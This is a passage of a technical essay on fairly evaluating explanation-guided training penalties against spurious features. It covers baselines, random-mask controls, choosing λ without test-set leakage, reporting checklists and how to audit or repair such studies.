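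| Training | Two centres, correlated | Two centres, balanced | Two views, correlated | Two views, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 ± 0.05 | 0.93 ± 0.01 | 0.20 ± 0.03 | 0.76 ± 0.02 |
| Masked images | 0.77 ± 0.09 | 0.90 ± 0.01 | 0.56 ± 0.16 | 0.50 ± 0.02 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 0.57 ± 0.09 | 0.93 ± 0.01 | 0.21 ± 0.04 | 0.75 ± 0.01 |
| GradMask | 0.74 ± 0.03 | 0.94 ± 0.00 | 0.49 ± 0.06 | 0.75 ± 0.01 |
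| ActDiff | 0.73 ± 0.03 | 0.63 ± 0.20 | 0.68 ± 0.05 | 0.60 ± 0.02 |

Neither gradient penalty beat masking on the correlated data. ActDiff beat masking by 0.12 on the two views, about 2.3 standard errors. But masking was no better than guessing on the balanced pneumonia images, while both gradient penalties came within 0.01 of the ordinary network.

Viviano and colleagues chose the settings with a 20-step search on the validation set, which had the same reversed correlation as the test set. Every method got the same number of steps, and every penalty the same range of λ, from 0.0001 to 10. A common range is not necessarily fair, because the penalties are on different scales. The search also used only one random seed. If 0.0001 was weak enough to leave training almost unchanged, a reliable search should have found an input-gradient network about as good as the ordinary one on the two-centre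 data. The input-gradient network's AUC of 0.57 suggests that the search selected a setting that did well with one seed and badly with others.

The masks also make other baselines possible. If only some images have the spurious feature, the developer can leave those images out of training. Rieger and colleagues did this with the skin photographs and nearly matched CDEP. This approach is impossible on Decoy MNIST because every training image has a swatch.

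Reweighting keeps all the images but gives each group the same total weight. With N images in G groups, each image in a group of size n gets a weight of N/(Gn). On Waterbirds, an image of a waterbird on land would get a weight of 21.4, and an image of a landbird on land would get 0.34. The developer needs to know whether each background is land or water, which an outline of the bird does not show. Reweighting also fails if a group is empty, as with malignant lesions that have patches.

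Weight decay uses no annotations, so including it as a baseline tests whether annotations are needed. The developer should search the same range of weight decay with and without the penalty, since a network with a tuned penalty and default weight decay may perform worse than one with no penalty and tuned weight decay. If the developer has shifted examples, retraining the last layer on them is another necessary baseline.

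### The same penalty with wrong masks

A penalty may beat all these baselines for reasons unrelated to which pixels the masks mark. To test this, the developer keeps the penalty and changes the masks. Random masks should cover as many pixels as the real ones and have similar shapes. Wrong masks can mark the relevant region. If the gain remains, correct annotations did not cause it.

The control masks must also avoid places where the spurious feature appears in other images. In Decoy MNIST, the swatch appears in a random corner of each image. If one image has its swatch at the top left and its control mask covers the bottom right, the penalty still makes the network less sensitive to a corner where other images have theirs. Control masks for this dataset should therefore avoid all four corners.

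In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) used wrong masks to test HINT and SCR, two methods for answering questions about images that each add a loss term based on gradients. HINT penalises a network when its ranking of image regions by importance differs from a person's. SCR penalises it when an unimportant region affects the correct answer more than an important one does. Both had raised accuracy by 8 to 10 points on VQA-CP, the benchmark whose common answers differ between training and test.

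The researchers trained both methods with the human annotations, with inverted annotations that marked the irrelevant regions as important, and with random importance scores. They also tried a loss term that used no annotations and simply pushed the scores of all answers towards zero. The table gives the main variants' test accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs.

| Training | All questions | Yes/no | Number | Other |
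|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra loss | 40.1 | 41.1 | 12.0 | 47.2 |
| HINT, human annotations | 48.2 | 65.2 | 13.8 | 47.5 |
| HINT, inverted annotations | 48.0 | 67.2 | 13.5 | 47.1 |
| HINT, random annotations | 48.1 | 66.9 | 13.8 | 46.9 |
| SCR, human annotations | 49.1 | 70.3 | 11.5 | 48.0 |
| SCR, inverted annotations | 49.2 | 73.4 | 11.5 | 46.4 |
| SCR, random annotations | 49.1 | 74.7 | 12.2 | 45.1 |
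| Answer scores pushed towards zero | 48.9 | 69.8 | 11.3 | 47.8 |

HINT gained 8.1 points with human annotations and 8.0 with random ones. Nearly all the improvement was on yes/no questions. "No" is the more common answer in training and "yes" at test, so anything that weakens the network's tendency to answer "no" raises the score. Shrestha and colleagues concluded that the methods worked by regularization, which made the network less likely to default to the usual training answers.

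The SCR variants had equal totals but differed by question type. On the "other" questions, SCR scored 2.9 points higher with human annotations than with random ones, but it lost this advantage on the yes/no questions. The human annotations may have had some effect, but the loss term without annotations did almost as well on the "other" questions, at 47.8%, so the result gives little reason to collect human annotations.

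Shrestha and colleagues also point out that both methods lowered training accuracy, which they would not expect from a network that had learned to use the right regions. This is weaker evidence, because ignoring an informative spurious feature also lowers accuracy on data like the training data.

The paper lists the weight of each loss term but not the data used to choose it. For the loss term without annotations, the main text gives a weight of 1 and the appendix gives 2. If the weights were chosen to suit the human annotations, the random annotations were at a disadvantage, and their equally good result is even stronger evidence against HINT and SCR.

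Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, dispute how far such negative results apply. They argue that the image features in these systems often lack the information the annotations are supposed to point to, and that the methods work much better when the evaluation corrects for this. If a region's features do not describe the object in it, even a correct annotation directs the network to the wrong information, so a test of random against human annotations would compare two kinds of poor guidance.

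### Studies in which correct annotations helped

In *VISFIS* (2022), Ying, Hase and Bansal found a benefit that random annotations did not reproduce. Their method adds four terms to the usual prediction loss. These train the network to answer correctly from the important regions alone, give uncertain predictions from unimportant regions alone, assign no importance to unimportant regions, and produce explanations that match a person's. One of their datasets, CLEVR-XAI, contains computer-generated images with exact masks of the relevant objects. They also included a baseline that deletes random regions during training and needs no annotations. The table gives accuracy in per cent on shifted test questions.

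| Training | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.8 | 31.8 | 28.8 |
| Random deletion, no annotations | 39.1 | 31.7 | 29.3 |
| VisFIS, human or exact annotations | 43.8 | 34.9 | 31.2 |
| VisFIS, random annotations | 33.3 | 29.9 | 27.5 |

On CLEVR-XAI, VisFIS beat random deletion by 4.7 points and its own random-annotation version by 10.5. The smaller figure is probably the fairer estimate of how much the annotations help, because the random-annotation version seems likely to have used weights tuned for correct annotations. Random annotations lowered in-distribution accuracy from 71.4% to 69.7%, but a separate search for that version could have reduced the weights of the extra terms to nearly zero and recovered about the ordinary network's accuracy. A control for the masks needs its own search over λ, just as a baseline does.

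Most of the gain did not come from the explanation penalty. The term that removes importance from unimportant regions reached 38.9% on its own, slightly less than random deletion without annotations. Training the network to answer from the important regions alone reached 40.9%, and matching a person's explanations reached 41.6%.

Ying and colleagues selected models on a development set with the same distribution as the training data. Selecting this way usually favours a weak penalty, but it did less harm here because VisFIS also raised in-distribution accuracy, to 72.8%. Across their CLEVR-XAI models, in-distribution and shifted accuracy correlated at about 0.86.

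Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BERT, are you paying attention?*, tested a penalty that pushes a language model's attention (the weights it uses to combine information from different words) towards words that people marked as reasons for the label. As a control, they used the same number of randomly selected words, taken from outside the human selection where possible. On ordinary data, the human-marked and random words often gave similar gains. With 500 film reviews and one version of the penalty, both raised BERT's F1 score from 0.74 to 0.92.

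The human annotations were more useful when the researchers added a strong spurious correlation. In up to 75% of the training reviews, they replaced the sentence-ending punctuation with exclamation marks if the review was positive and question marks if it was negative. With 75% altered, BERT without a penalty scored 0.55 on unaltered reviews, where the punctuation was uninformative. A squared-error penalty raised this to 0.83 with human annotations but only to 0.57 with random words. However, the model trained with human annotations still followed misleading punctuation, scoring 0.01 on reviews where the punctuation indicated the opposite label.

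The random words in this experiment never included the planted exclamation and question marks, so the control also directed attention away from the spurious feature. The difference between the two versions therefore measures only the added benefit of pointing to the right words.

Herrewijnen and colleagues chose the learning rate and λ by F1 score on a development set, using 20 trials, and then trained with three seeds. Their tables list one λ for each version of the penalty, with no separate value for random words. For 500 unaltered reviews and the squared-error penalty, they selected a λ of 0.34 from a range of 0.1 to 100. In the experiment with 50% altered reviews, higher values of λ gave better results on misleading punctuation with human annotations. Choosing λ on ordinary reviews could therefore have hidden much of the human annotations' benefit.

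On Waterbirds with fully matched backgrounds, Rao and colleagues raised worst-group accuracy from 43.4% to 56.1%. Another loss reached 51.1%. If their ± figures are standard deviations over the four runs, the gain to 56.1% is more than five standard errors. It is harder to attribute, though, because they state no selection rule with the result and the only baseline is an unguided network.

They also reversed the task, so that the network had to classify the background while the boxes marked the region to ignore. Worst-group accuracy rose from 56.6% to 62.8%. This makes it more plausible that the boxes directed the network to the right region, but general regularization could have improved both tasks. Training the bird classifier with boxes placed on the background would distinguish between the two explanations.

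An improved explanation score cannot replace this control. On the pneumonia images of Viviano and colleagues, ActDiff raised AUC from 0.20 to 0.68, while the overlap between the input gradient and the marked region fell from 0.10 to 0.08.

### Repeating the whole search

The remaining control concerns chance. A developer who compares two methods should train both on the same data splits, with the same random seeds where possible, and analyse the differences. Suppose five repeats give these accuracies, which are invented:

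| Repeat | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty (%) | 70 | 74 | 72 | 78 | 76 | 74.0 |
| Penalty (%) | 73 | 76 | 75 | 80 | 79 | 76.6 |
| Difference (points) | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2.6 |

Treating the two rows as unrelated gives a 95% confidence interval for the gain of −1.8 to 7.0 points, which includes zero. Using the five paired differences gives 1.9 to 3.3 points. Pairing helps because a split that is hard for one method is also hard for the other. Sharing only the initial weights may help less, since the penalty soon makes the two training runs diverge.

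Each repeat should include a new search for λ. Suppose that, because the validation sets were small, half of all searches in the two-feature example chose λ = 1 and the other half chose λ = 10. Accuracy on reversed data would be 57.4% after half of the searches and 81.6% after the rest, averaging 69.5%. A developer who searched once, got λ = 10, and trained ten networks whose accuracies had a standard deviation of one point would report an interval of about 80.9% to 82.3%. That interval describes only networks trained at λ = 10, and someone who applies the whole method to new data has an even chance of getting an accuracy 24 points lower.

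Viviano and colleagues' ± figures have this limitation because they come from ten networks trained after a single search. For their significance test, Shrestha and colleagues averaged five runs and compared the methods over 5,000 subsets of the test questions, which accounts for chance in the choice of questions but not for differences between training runs. Ying and colleagues accounted for both by repeatedly resampling the random seeds and the test questions together. With medical images, the developer should resample patients instead of individual images.

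Ten repeats of a 20-trial search for two methods take 400 training runs, plus 20 for the final networks. Resampling the trials of one finished search would take much less compute, but it is unreliable. Tang and colleagues tested this on simulated searches with 50 trials, and their nominal 95% intervals for the expected best of 20 trials contained the true value only about 70% of the time. A developer without enough compute for full repeats can more safely try fewer values of λ in each search, as long as the baseline's search is reduced by the same amount.

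## Reporting the result and checking someone else's

Readers can judge a reported gain only if they know which data the researchers used to choose λ, how many settings they tried, and how much they tuned the baseline. A paper on an explanation penalty should therefore state:

- The source and size of every split, with the number of patients or other independent units in each group. The smallest group limits how reliably anyone could have chosen λ.
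- How often the spurious feature matches the label in each split. Otherwise "validation set" could mean an in-distribution set or a shifted one.
- The values of λ tried and the number of training runs, for every method and including pilot runs. Readers need these numbers to estimate selection optimism and to see whether the best λ was at the edge of the grid.
- The selection rule, including the data, the score, the treatment of ties and the rule for stopping training. Picking the best moment to stop is a form of selection too.
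- The chosen λ and the exact formula for the loss, because λ has no fixed scale.
- The full penalty curve. A gain at several neighbouring strengths is less likely to be luck than a gain at only one.
- In-distribution and worst-group results, which show what the penalty costs if conditions stay the same and whether it helps where the spurious feature misleads.
- The number of random seeds, and intervals with a note on what they cover. An interval over seeds leaves out chance in the choice of test images.
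- How often anyone looked at test scores before settling on λ.

The formula matters because programs scale the penalty differently. If a program averages the cross-entropy over a batch of 100 images but sums the penalty, λ = 1 has the same effect as λ = 100 in a program that averages both.

A look at the test set counts if it could have influenced a later decision. Plotting test accuracy after every pass through the training data counts, even if the researchers had no rule for using the plot.

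### What existing checklists ask for

Some of these items are already on checklists that journals and conferences give to authors. *REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) lists 32 questions, agreed on by 19 researchers from several disciplines, for studies that use a model's performance as evidence for a scientific claim. Research on new training methods is outside its scope, but Kapoor and colleagues note that parts of the list could be useful there too.

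Several questions in Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues' *REFORMS checklist template* apply directly to the choice of λ. Authors have to describe their data splits and how they selected the reported model. For hyperparameters, they have to give the range they used, why that range is sensible, how they picked the best configuration, and all the final values. They also have to justify their baselines and the score they used for selection.

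Another item calls for authors to justify that their modelling steps used only training data. Researchers who chose λ by test accuracy could not do so truthfully. But none of the 32 questions covers how many settings the authors tried, or whether a spurious correlation holds in the validation data.

Conference checklists are less specific about the data. IJCAI's *Reproducibility* page for its 2026 AI conference has an item on the number and range of values tried for each hyperparameter, "along with the criterion used for selecting the final parameter setting". AAAI's *Reproducibility Checklist* (2023), from another AI conference, has the same wording. "Highest accuracy" would satisfy this item without revealing which images the authors used. The answer may also be just "yes", as in the *Reproducibility Checklist* (2025) attached to one paper, so a reader still has to find the details in the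 paper.

IJCAI doesn't require authors to submit the form. Its reviewers rate each paper's results as convincing, credible or irreproducible, and only a convincing rating requires the paper to meet the item on hyperparameter search.

NeurIPS (2022), a large machine-learning conference, asked authors whether they had specified their data splits, their hyperparameters and how they chose them, and wanted the important details in the main paper. The 2026 version of its *paper information checklist* also requires claims to match how far the results can be expected to generalise. A paper that chose λ using x-rays from a second hospital would therefore have to limit its claim to that kind of shift. ACL's *Reproducibility Checklist*, from a 2021 conference on language processing, is more useful for counting trials. It asks for the exact number of training and evaluation runs, and for the validation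 score corresponding to each test result.

### A model methods paragraph and results table

The following paragraph contains the details a reader needs. The study and all its numbers are invented.

> We trained on x-rays from 8,000 patients at hospital A, where the corner tag matches the diagnosis in 95% of images, and held out another 1,000 patients there for in-distribution validation. At hospital B, the tag is unrelated to the diagnosis. We used 800 of its patients for shifted validation and 2,000 for testing, with equal numbers in the four groups defined by diagnosis and tag. Each patient contributed one image. We averaged both loss terms over the batch, trained for 20 passes, and tried λ = 0, 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 with five seeds each. We had decided in advance to select by worst-group accuracy on the shifted validation set, treat strengths within three points of the best as tied,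 and take the tied strength with the highest in-distribution accuracy. This gave λ = 1. For the baseline, we tried six values of weight decay with the same data, seeds and rule. We then trained ten new networks at each λ and ten at the baseline's chosen weight decay, and scored all 70 on the test set in one session. Nobody had looked at test scores before then. The intervals come from resampling patients and seeds together.

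The penalty curve for this study has one row for each λ. All values are accuracies in per cent.

| λ (invented data) | In-distribution validation, average | Shifted validation, worst group | Test, average | Test, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.2 | 58.6 | 77.9 | 57.9 |
| 0.01 | 94.1 | 60.3 | 78.8 | 60.0 |
| 0.1 | 93.7 | 68.9 | 82.3 | 67.8 |
| 1 | 91.3 | 77.6 | 85.4 | 76.4 |
| 10 | 88.7 | 77.1 | 85.6 | 78.0 |
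| 100 | 71.7 | 61.2 | 69.0 | 60.5 |

The main results table compares the networks that different selection rules would pick:

| Network (invented data) | Data used for selection | Chosen λ | In-distribution accuracy (%) | Worst-group test accuracy (%), with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty, tuned weight decay | Shifted validation | 0 | 93.9 | 60.9 (56.6 to 65.2) |
| Penalty | In-distribution validation | 0 | 94.2 | 57.9 (53.6 to 62.2) |
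| Penalty | Shifted validation | 1 | 91.3 | 76.4 (72.7 to 80.1) |
| Penalty, upper bound | Test set | 10 | 88.7 | 78.0 |

The main result is the 15.5-point gain of the penalised network with λ = 1 over the tuned baseline. The paper should report a separate interval for that difference, computed from the same test patients for both networks. It should also report, next to the gain, that the penalty lowers in-distribution accuracy by 2.6 points.

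### Reporting test-set selection

Test-set selection is harmless when the researchers label it clearly and don't use it as the main result. In the invented study, 78.0% is an upper bound only for those six strengths and those test images, because no rule for picking one of the strengths could have produced a higher average. A finer grid or another test sample might produce a higher one. The row has no interval because an ordinary one would ignore that 78.0% is the highest of six scores.

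The label should also state what information the selection used, for example "upper bound, λ chosen with labelled test images from hospital B". The paper should also give the score under a selection rule that a user could apply, and the gap between the two scores. Here the gap is 1.6 points for a user with a shifted validation set and 20.1 points for one who has only in-distribution data.

If λ = 1 and λ = 10 were equally good and their errors were independent, the selection optimism would be about 1.1 points, so luck could explain most of the 1.6-point gap but not the 20.1-point gap. Reporting only the upper bound would hide the larger gap.

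The researchers should compute test scores for the whole curve only after they have fixed λ. If they see that λ = 10 did better and change their headline result, they have selected on the test set.

### What studies of leakage have counted

Choosing λ on the test set is a form of data leakage. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) defines leakage as a spurious relationship between the features and the label that arises from how researchers collected, sampled or processed the data. It identifies 22 papers documenting such errors in 17 fields, affecting 294 studies.

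Kapoor and Narayanan's 2022 preprint, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, gives a different count of 329 studies from 20 papers. A running list on the project's website, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 648 studies in 30 fields by May 2024. The preprint included all 62 studies in a radiology review, while the website includes only 16. That correction probably explains why the total fell before it rose.

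Kapoor and Narayanan call their total a lower bound. They did not draw a representative sample of papers, so the counts don't show what share of all studies is affected. They sort leakage into eight types under three headings. The last column illustrates these headings with the datasets and features discussed earlier.

| Heading | Types | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No clean separation of training and test data | No test set; preprocessing both sets together; selecting features on both sets; duplicates | Fitting the colour rule that finds skin patches on all the images before splitting them |
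| Illegitimate features | A single type, which includes features that stand in for the label | A chest tube that doctors insert after the diagnosis |
| Test data that do not represent the population in the claim | Test data older than training data; dependent samples; biased sampling | Photographs of the same lesion in both the training and test sets |

Choosing a hyperparameter on the test set has no separate type, so the 294 studies provide no estimate of how many researchers have done it. It fits best under the first heading, which covers modelling and evaluation as well as preprocessing. *Bridging Discovery and Treatment* (2025), a review of cancer biomarkers, explicitly lists this practice as a form of leakage.

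A hospital tag also fits the definition of leakage. If researchers claim that a model works at other hospitals but test it only on x-rays with the same misleading tags, their test data don't represent the population in the claim. They could overstate the model's accuracy at those hospitals even if they kept the test set out of every decision.

Kapoor and Narayanan also examined 12 studies on predicting civil wars that had published complete code and data. Four contained leakage, the same four that claimed complex models beat logistic regression. After correction, the complex models had no advantage in three, and in the fourth their lead in AUC fell from 0.14 to 0.01. According to the preprint, nobody could have found these errors by reading the papers alone.

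Nine of the 12 studies compared models without any measure of uncertainty. One reported an AUC of 0.85 on test data with only 11 outbreaks of war. Kapoor and Narayanan calculated a 95% interval of 0.66 to 0.95 for that AUC. Worst-group accuracy can be just as uncertain when the smallest group has few images.

### Auditing a paper

Because the text of a paper can hide such errors, a reader who wants to check how the authors chose λ should look at the code as well:

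1. Find the sentence that states how the authors chose λ. It may be in an appendix or a footnote, and earlier versions may word it differently, as they do for CDEP.
2. Find the validation split in the code. Start from the line that picks the best λ or saves the best network, and trace which files supply its score. A variable named "validation" may load the test images.
3. Check whether the spurious correlation holds in that split by counting how often each label occurs with each value of the spurious feature.
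4. Count the trials for each method, using configuration files and saved results as well as the text. Note which settings the authors tuned for the penalised network but left at default values for the baseline.
5. Compare the gain with the likely selection optimism, estimated from the number of trials and the size of the group behind the score.
6. Decide whether the claim stands, weakens or cannot be judged.

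The decision depends on what the authors claim as well as on how they chose λ:

| Finding | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Authors chose λ without test images, tuned all methods equally, and used selection data that a user in the claimed setting would have | Stands, if the gain exceeds its uncertainty |
| Authors chose λ on the test set, and the gain is much larger than the optimism | Weakens: a good λ exists, but users may not be able to find it |
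| Authors chose λ on the test set, and the gain is similar to the optimism | Weakens: luck could explain the gain |
| Authors tuned the penalised network more than the baseline | Weakens: the tuning could explain some or all of the gain |
| Selection data unknown | Cannot be judged, except for a claim that a good λ exists, if the gain is large enough |

A failed audit does not prove that the penalty is useless. Princeton University's page makes the same point about reproducibility failures in general, which may mean only that the evidence is too weak or that the claim holds in fewer circumstances than claimed.

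### A paper that states only that λ was "tuned"

Suppose a paper reports that a penalty raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 73% to 77%. Its only sentence on how λ was selected says that the authors "tuned" it. The paper gives one score per method and has no public code.

The sentence doesn't identify the data. The data may be the standard validation set (which is shifted because its backgrounds are balanced), a random part of the training images, or the test set. The reader cannot tell which without the code.

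The number of trials is also unknown, so the reader cannot judge the claim and can only try plausible values. At about 75% accuracy on 642 images, the standard deviation is 1.7 points. If the settings were chosen on the test set and were equally good with independent errors, the optimism would be 2.2 points for six settings and 3.2 for twenty. That could explain most of the four-point gain, even before accounting for luck in training. If the settings were chosen on the standard validation set, the test score contains no selection optimism, although a four-point difference between single networks could still be chance.

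A gain of 20 points would be too large to explain by luck in selecting λ, so the reader could at least accept that some value of λ improves worst-group accuracy.

The reader can ask the authors which images they used, which values of λ they tried and whether they tuned the baseline in the same way, but they may not reply. Kapoor and colleagues cite a study in which researchers requested code and data for 204 papers in *Science* and only 44% of authors responded. They also cite a check of 1,792 biomedical papers whose authors had promised to share data on request, in which 93% did not.

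### Repairing a study that used its test set

For researchers who have already chosen λ on their test set, the strongest repair is to collect a new test sample. They keep λ and every other setting fixed, then score the penalised network and the baseline on images from new patients. The formula for sizing validation groups also gives the number of new images they need.

The researchers should compare the gain on the new images with the gain on the old ones, because the new images may be harder, as Recht and colleagues found for ImageNet. For Decoy MNIST, they need digits they have not used before. Adding new random shades to the old test digits is not enough, because any lucky fit to those digits would remain.

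Testing on a new sample removes the luck from the reported score. But the researchers chose λ using shifted images, so the result still doesn't show how the method performs for someone who has no such images.

If new data are unavailable, the researchers can randomly split the old test set in half by patient or another independent unit. They choose λ again on one half, using the whole original grid, and measure accuracy on the other. Then they swap the halves and average the two results. If they saved the networks from every λ, this requires no new training.

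This turns half of the old test set into a shifted validation set, so the claim has to change accordingly. It also makes each measurement noisier. A worst group of 642 images shrinks to 321, which raises the standard deviation at 85% accuracy from 1.4 to 2.0 points. Splitting the set also doesn't undo earlier exposure, because if previous test scores led the researchers to change the network or narrow the grid, those decisions used images from both halves.

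They could also choose λ again without test images, for example by swapping the marked regions between validation images, and keep the old test set for measurement. They have to pick that selection rule before comparing test scores, because trying five rules and reporting the one with the best test score is still selecting on the test set.

When none of this is possible, the researchers can restate the claim. "The penalty raises worst-group accuracy to 78%" becomes "At the best of six strengths, chosen on the test set, worst-group accuracy was 78%." The new sentence is true and requires no extra work, but it doesn't estimate the accuracy a user would get. If the lead over the baseline is small, we still don't know which method is better.
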